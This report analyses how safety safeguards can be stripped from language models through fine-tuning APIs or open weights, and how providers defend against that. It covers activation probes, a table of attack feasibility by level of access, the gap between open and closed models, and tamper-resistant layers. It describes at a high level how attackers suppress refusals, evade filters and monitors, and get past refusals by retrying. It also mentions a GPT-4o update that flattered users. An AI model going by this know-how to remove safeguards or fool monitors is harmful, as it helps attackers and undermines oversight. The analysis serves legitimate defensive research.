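Ordinary filters read only text. A provider can also read the activations inside the model while it processes a request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a simple monitor of this kind, called a linear probe. It takes the activations h at the last token of the input and computes

σ(a · h + b)

where training sets the numbers in a and b. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the provider chooses the value above which it blocks or reviews a request. Because this is one small calculation on numbers the model has already produced, it adds very little computing time.

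The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some on ordinary tasks and some with attacks designed to hide harmful content from text filters. They trained one probe on activations from several of these copies, then tested it on new requests and on copies not used to train it. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven test sets of each kind.

| Monitor | Models tuned for ordinary tasks | Models tuned by an attacker |
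|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |
| A separate leading model | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
| The tuned model judging its own input | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| Linear probe | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |

The probe averaged over 99% on the attacked models, including on kinds of attack missing from its training data. A probe trained only on plain text generalised poorly, but adding one family of attacks to its training data improved it sharply.

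At 99.6% accuracy, a monitor still misjudges about 4,000 of every million requests. The researchers also detected harmful content along at least 100 independent directions in the activations, so a single probe might miss harm that shows up in a direction it doesn't read.

The probe was not tested against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to mislead it. This is a serious gap because the attacker chooses the training data for the model whose activations the probe reads. A provider could combine the probe with a separate model that reads the text, since the attacker can't retrain that model.

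### Suspension and deletion

When a provider detects abuse, it can stop serving the tuned model or suspend the account. Microsoft, for example, can temporarily block a customer's Azure OpenAI resource when its abuse detection finds unusual patterns of use. A provider can also remove every tuned version of a model at once by retiring the base model.

Because hosted models stay on the provider's servers, the provider can also correct its earlier mistakes. If researchers publish a new attack or a better auditing method, the provider can re-examine models it approved months ago. The simplest audit costs around $1 per model, so checking 10,000 stored models would cost about $10,000. The provider would need to keep the training files, or at least some record of them, because the auditor uses them to work out how to prompt a model.

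The provider cannot recover answers that an attacker has already copied, but it can prevent new ones by deleting the model. Deletion matters most when the attacker needs continuing help with a long project.

### What ends with a download

Once an attacker downloads the weights, the provider's filters, logs and probes no longer apply to that copy. The provider can't recall it, and closing the attacker's account has no effect on it.

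Mistakes in the final audit matter more when customers can download the model. Suppose an audit misses 44% of hostile models, as the agent with all tools did, and a monitor later stops half of those. On a closed service, 22% of the hostile models would get past both checks. If customers can download the models, the monitor never runs and all 44% get through. The real advantage of a second check may be smaller, because an attack that evades one detector may also evade the other.

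Downloading has this effect even when the customer receives only an adapter, as on Tinker, because the base model is open. An adapter for Gemini or GPT-4.1 would be of little use to someone without a copy of the base model.

A service that hands over weights could still audit them first. It has the training data, the original model and the tuned model, which is everything Egler and colleagues' auditing agent needed. But a customer it turned away could train the same open model elsewhere without an audit.

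## Which attacks are feasible at each level of access

An attacker's options depend mostly on who holds the weights, and much less on which settings a provider lets customers change. The table compares seven kinds of attack at four levels of access. The first two columns cover closed models, whose weights stay with the provider. With fixed settings, the customer supplies only the data and, for reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader. With adjustable settings, the customer also chooses values such as the learning rate.

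An attack is feasible if it works with ordinary effort, limited if it works only in part or depends on what the provider allows, and impossible if the access does not include the operation it requires. Entries marked E are based on experiments with that kind of access, and those marked R are inferred from documentation or from experiments with other kinds of access.

| Attack | Closed service, fixed settings | Closed service, adjustable settings | Low-level training API | Full weights |
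|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on harmful data | Feasible: ordinary settings are enough if the file passes screening (R) | Feasible: several closed models scored 0.8 or more on StrongREJECT (E) | Feasible: adapters are enough (R) | Feasible: average score of 0.82 on 21 models (E) |
| Preference training | Limited: the provider can set a high beta (R) | Feasible: the customer can set a low beta (R) | Feasible: the customer writes the loss (R) | Feasible: nobody checks the pairs (R) |
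| Training with a hostile reward | Limited: the provider can check the grader and add a KL penalty (R) | Limited: same controls, and few models on offer (R) | Feasible: the customer chooses reward and penalty (R) | Feasible: 96% average success on five models (E) |
| Full-parameter training on large new datasets | Limited: the provider chooses the method and can read the text (R) | Limited: no documented setting selects it (R) | Limited: adapters only (R) | Limited: filtered biology knowledge withstood up to 10,000 steps (E) |
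| Weight editing | Impossible: weights stay with the provider (R) | Impossible: same reason (R) | Impossible on the service, possible on a downloaded base model (R) | Feasible: harmful answers rose from 13% to 85% on one model (E) |
| Activation changes | Impossible: only the provider's software handles them (R) | Impossible: same reason (R) | Impossible on the service, possible on a downloaded base model (R) | Feasible: suppressed refusals in 13 models (E) |
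| Running without filters | Limited: needs the provider's approval (R) | Limited: same reason (R) | Feasible once the customer downloads the adapter (R) | Feasible: the user runs the model (R) |

Only six of the 28 entries are based on experiments, and five of those are in the last column. The sixth is supervised training on closed services, which Murphy and colleagues tested. The nearest experiment to a service with fixed settings is the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a hostile reward, but they rewarded bad advice rather than compliance with harmful requests.

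The two closed columns differ only for preference training, and no experiment supports that difference. Adjustable settings still help an attacker search for a stronger attack, and Labunets and colleagues used them to learn about Gemini from its reported loss. If a provider combined fixed settings with a defence that works under those settings, the first entry in the table could change from feasible to limited.

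File size limits would do little to stop someone from teaching a closed model a new subject. Google accepts 1 GB files for Gemini, which hold roughly 250 million tokens at about four bytes per token. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to attack their filtered models. The bigger obstacles are that customers can't choose full-parameter training and that any provider that screens training data should notice a gigabyte of text about dangerous biology.

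### How strong a model the attacker can reach

The table does not distinguish between strong and weak models, but an unsafe version of a strong model is more useful to an attacker. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark score designed for comparisons over time. For each leading open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score.

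On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

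Other measures mostly give a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI used its index of general capability and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public benchmarks may therefore overstate open models' capabilities.

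*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models in cybersecurity using a specialised version of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. The best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

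The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate in July from its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 separate exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

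Open models can do serious harm even when they are several months behind. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers also don't always have to remove much safety training first. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

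A developer can try to weaken an open model in one dangerous field. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training data before publishing the weights. If the filtering worked, Kimi's general score overstates its usefulness to an attacker for hacking. An attacker could try to restore the missing skills with further training, but mixed results on data filtering make it hard to predict how much training that would take.

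Attackers using closed services are also limited to weaker models, because they can't tune the newest top models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google Cloud customers have been able to tune since November, scored 157 on Epoch AI's general index, while the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Earlier in the year, open models trailed the leaders by an average of 8 points. If that gap still held in October, the best open model would have scored about 161.

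By this rough estimate, the strongest closed models that outsiders can readily tune are no stronger than the best open ones. An attacker who chooses the closed service therefore accepts screening, filters and logs without getting a stronger model. The service saves the attacker from having to find hardware, but so does a low-level training API. Closed services would become more attractive to attackers if a company allowed tuning of its top models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166.

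### Should every tunable model count as an unsafe one?

Murphy and colleagues argue that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", equally capable and usable for any malicious purpose. They want companies to test a model's capabilities before offering it for tuning. They also want a formal argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

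Murphy and colleagues' experiments support much of this, but "equally capable" goes beyond the evidence. One of the four models they tested for general knowledge lost some of it, and they hardly covered long tasks with tools, where much of the danger from newer models lies. They also tested the services in 2025, when data screening was the main obstacle. A provider that combined screening with a constrained loss and an auditing agent might do better, although nobody has shown that this combination would stop a determined attacker.

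A version of a closed model fine-tuned through a hosted API stays under the provider's control. A company that treated fine-tuning access as equivalent to full weight access might wrongly conclude that publishing the weights would add no further risk.

When testing a model before release, it is sound to assume that its safeguards will fail. Testing the unsafe version wastes some time and money if the safeguards hold, but a company that wrongly relies on them may learn what the model can do from an attacker. OpenAI followed this reasoning when it trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the model.

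### What developers of open models can't do

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights create distinct problems. They point out that developers lose the ability to monitor or recall a model, and that several people may have altered it before it reaches its final user, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for harm.

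The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it if problems appear after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b because users have their own copies of the weights, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

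Casper and colleagues also note that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards in thousands of shared text models, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. These examples are stronger evidence than a laboratory attack because they show that people do use the freedom open weights give them, though they don't show how much of the harm would have happened anyway through closed services.

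The table's last three rows provide the main support for the claim that open weights are different. The difference is smaller for supervised training, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of the tampering studies they cite involved attacks on fine-tuning APIs. They also accept that enough training can undo any model's safeguards. Defences against tampering can at best make this more laborious, and even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

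One proposal is to use hosted fine-tuning as a trial before an open release. The developer would leave the training data unrestricted and watch what people do with the model, so hostile customers would have little reason to disguise their files. This could reveal misuse the developer had not expected. But an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them, so finding no misuse during the trial would not show that a release is safe.

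A trial also needs enough time for the developer to act on the findings. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights on 4 November, which left a few weeks at most.

### Does restricting weights miss the target?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a rule against publishing weights would leave the underlying problem in place, because Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards not only of Llama 2 but also of GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its fine-tuning service. Gomes also points to a gap in European law. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to count as significant.

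The argument relies on a 2023 attack that current services block, although newer attacks have replaced it. It also depends on most commercial models being open to fine-tuning, but the leading ones no longer are. Its biggest weakness is the inference that two models are equally exposed because the same training works on both, even though only one of them leaves the provider's control.

Gomes proposes putting controls in the chips that train and run models. The chips could keep a signed record of every training run above a set size and limit the computing power available to unregistered work. These measures could make large training runs visible, but they are poorly suited to preventing the removal of safeguards. Successful attacks have needed as little as five gradient steps or a single graphics card. Any threshold low enough to catch such jobs would also catch much ordinary work, and weight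 editing needs no training run. The proposal therefore has much the same gap that Gomes criticises in the European rules.

It would also take years to have an effect, because existing chips will stay in use and a few companies control the design and manufacture of new ones. Gomes acknowledges both problems.

The other half of the argument does not depend on fine-tuning. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the GPUs that AI needs, so open models are the main way for much of the world to build its own AI systems. Gomes expects that if countries without these regions lose access to open models, demand will move to places with less oversight. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from chip smuggling and from employees who use AI tools their employers have banned. Still, a restriction in one country would probably have little effect on weights published by developers elsewhere,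 such as the Chinese companies behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

Governments have been slow to impose such restrictions. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not cover open ones as of August 2026. The article also describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

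### Releasing only part of a model

Some researchers are looking for an intermediate level of access, in which users can train most of a model but can't modify a small part that protects it. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds two fixed layers after the model's last ordinary one. These are meant to stop harmful examples from changing the weights while leaving the model's answers unchanged.

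Let h be the list of numbers that reaches the new layers, written as a row. The developer collects harmful examples and finds directions in which their h has almost no component. A matrix W keeps only the part of h that lies in those directions. The first new layer multiplies h by the number

s = h W hᵀ

and the second divides it by s again, so the model's output stays the same. During training, a gate compares the ratio

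r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

with a threshold. If r is at or below the threshold, the gate blocks the gradient, and the example can't change any earlier layer.

Suppose h has two numbers and W keeps only the second. For a harmless example with h = (3, 4), s is 16, so the first layer produces (48, 64) and the second restores (3, 4). The ratio r is 4/5 = 0.8. For a harmful example with h = (5, 0.1), r is about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the model would learn from the harmless example but not from the harmful one.

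Huang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on 100 harmful examples. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers and what share of harmless examples the gate let through.

| Model and dataset | Before training | After training, unprotected | After training, protected | Harmless examples let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
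| Qwen, HarmfulBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama, HarmfulBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The set-up almost guarantees that the protection will look perfect, because the developer already held the attacker's training examples and chose a threshold that blocked all of them. If the gate blocks every example, training can't change the layers before it. A real attacker would use other data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples outside the developer's collection can get through and gradually weaken the protection. They also acknowledge that even small changes to the input can defeat strict blocking. A larger collection doesn't necessarily help, because the more harmful examples it holds, the fewer directions remain that none of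 them use.

On the BeaverTails data, honest users would also lose between a fifth and a third of their harmless examples. An earlier defence called Antibody, which needs no protected layers, did nearly as well in some of the tests, holding Llama to 0% on JailbreakBench and 7% on BeaverTails.

The method also assumes that the attacker can't remove, bypass or retrain the protected part, which is a strong assumption when the whole model runs on the attacker's computer. The two layers cancel each other out, so the model would answer just as well without them. Huang and colleagues suggest fusing them with neighbouring computations to make removal harder, but they discuss this only in theory. They also limit their claims to supervised training on a small budget. They did not test reinforcement learning, weight editing or changes to activations, all of which an attacker with most of the weights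 could attempt.

A developer could instead keep some layers on its own servers, so that the model can't run without them. The developer could then monitor use and cut off an attacker. But the user's computer and the server would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, or train a replacement to imitate it. Researchers don't yet know how quickly this gets harder as developers hide more of a large model.
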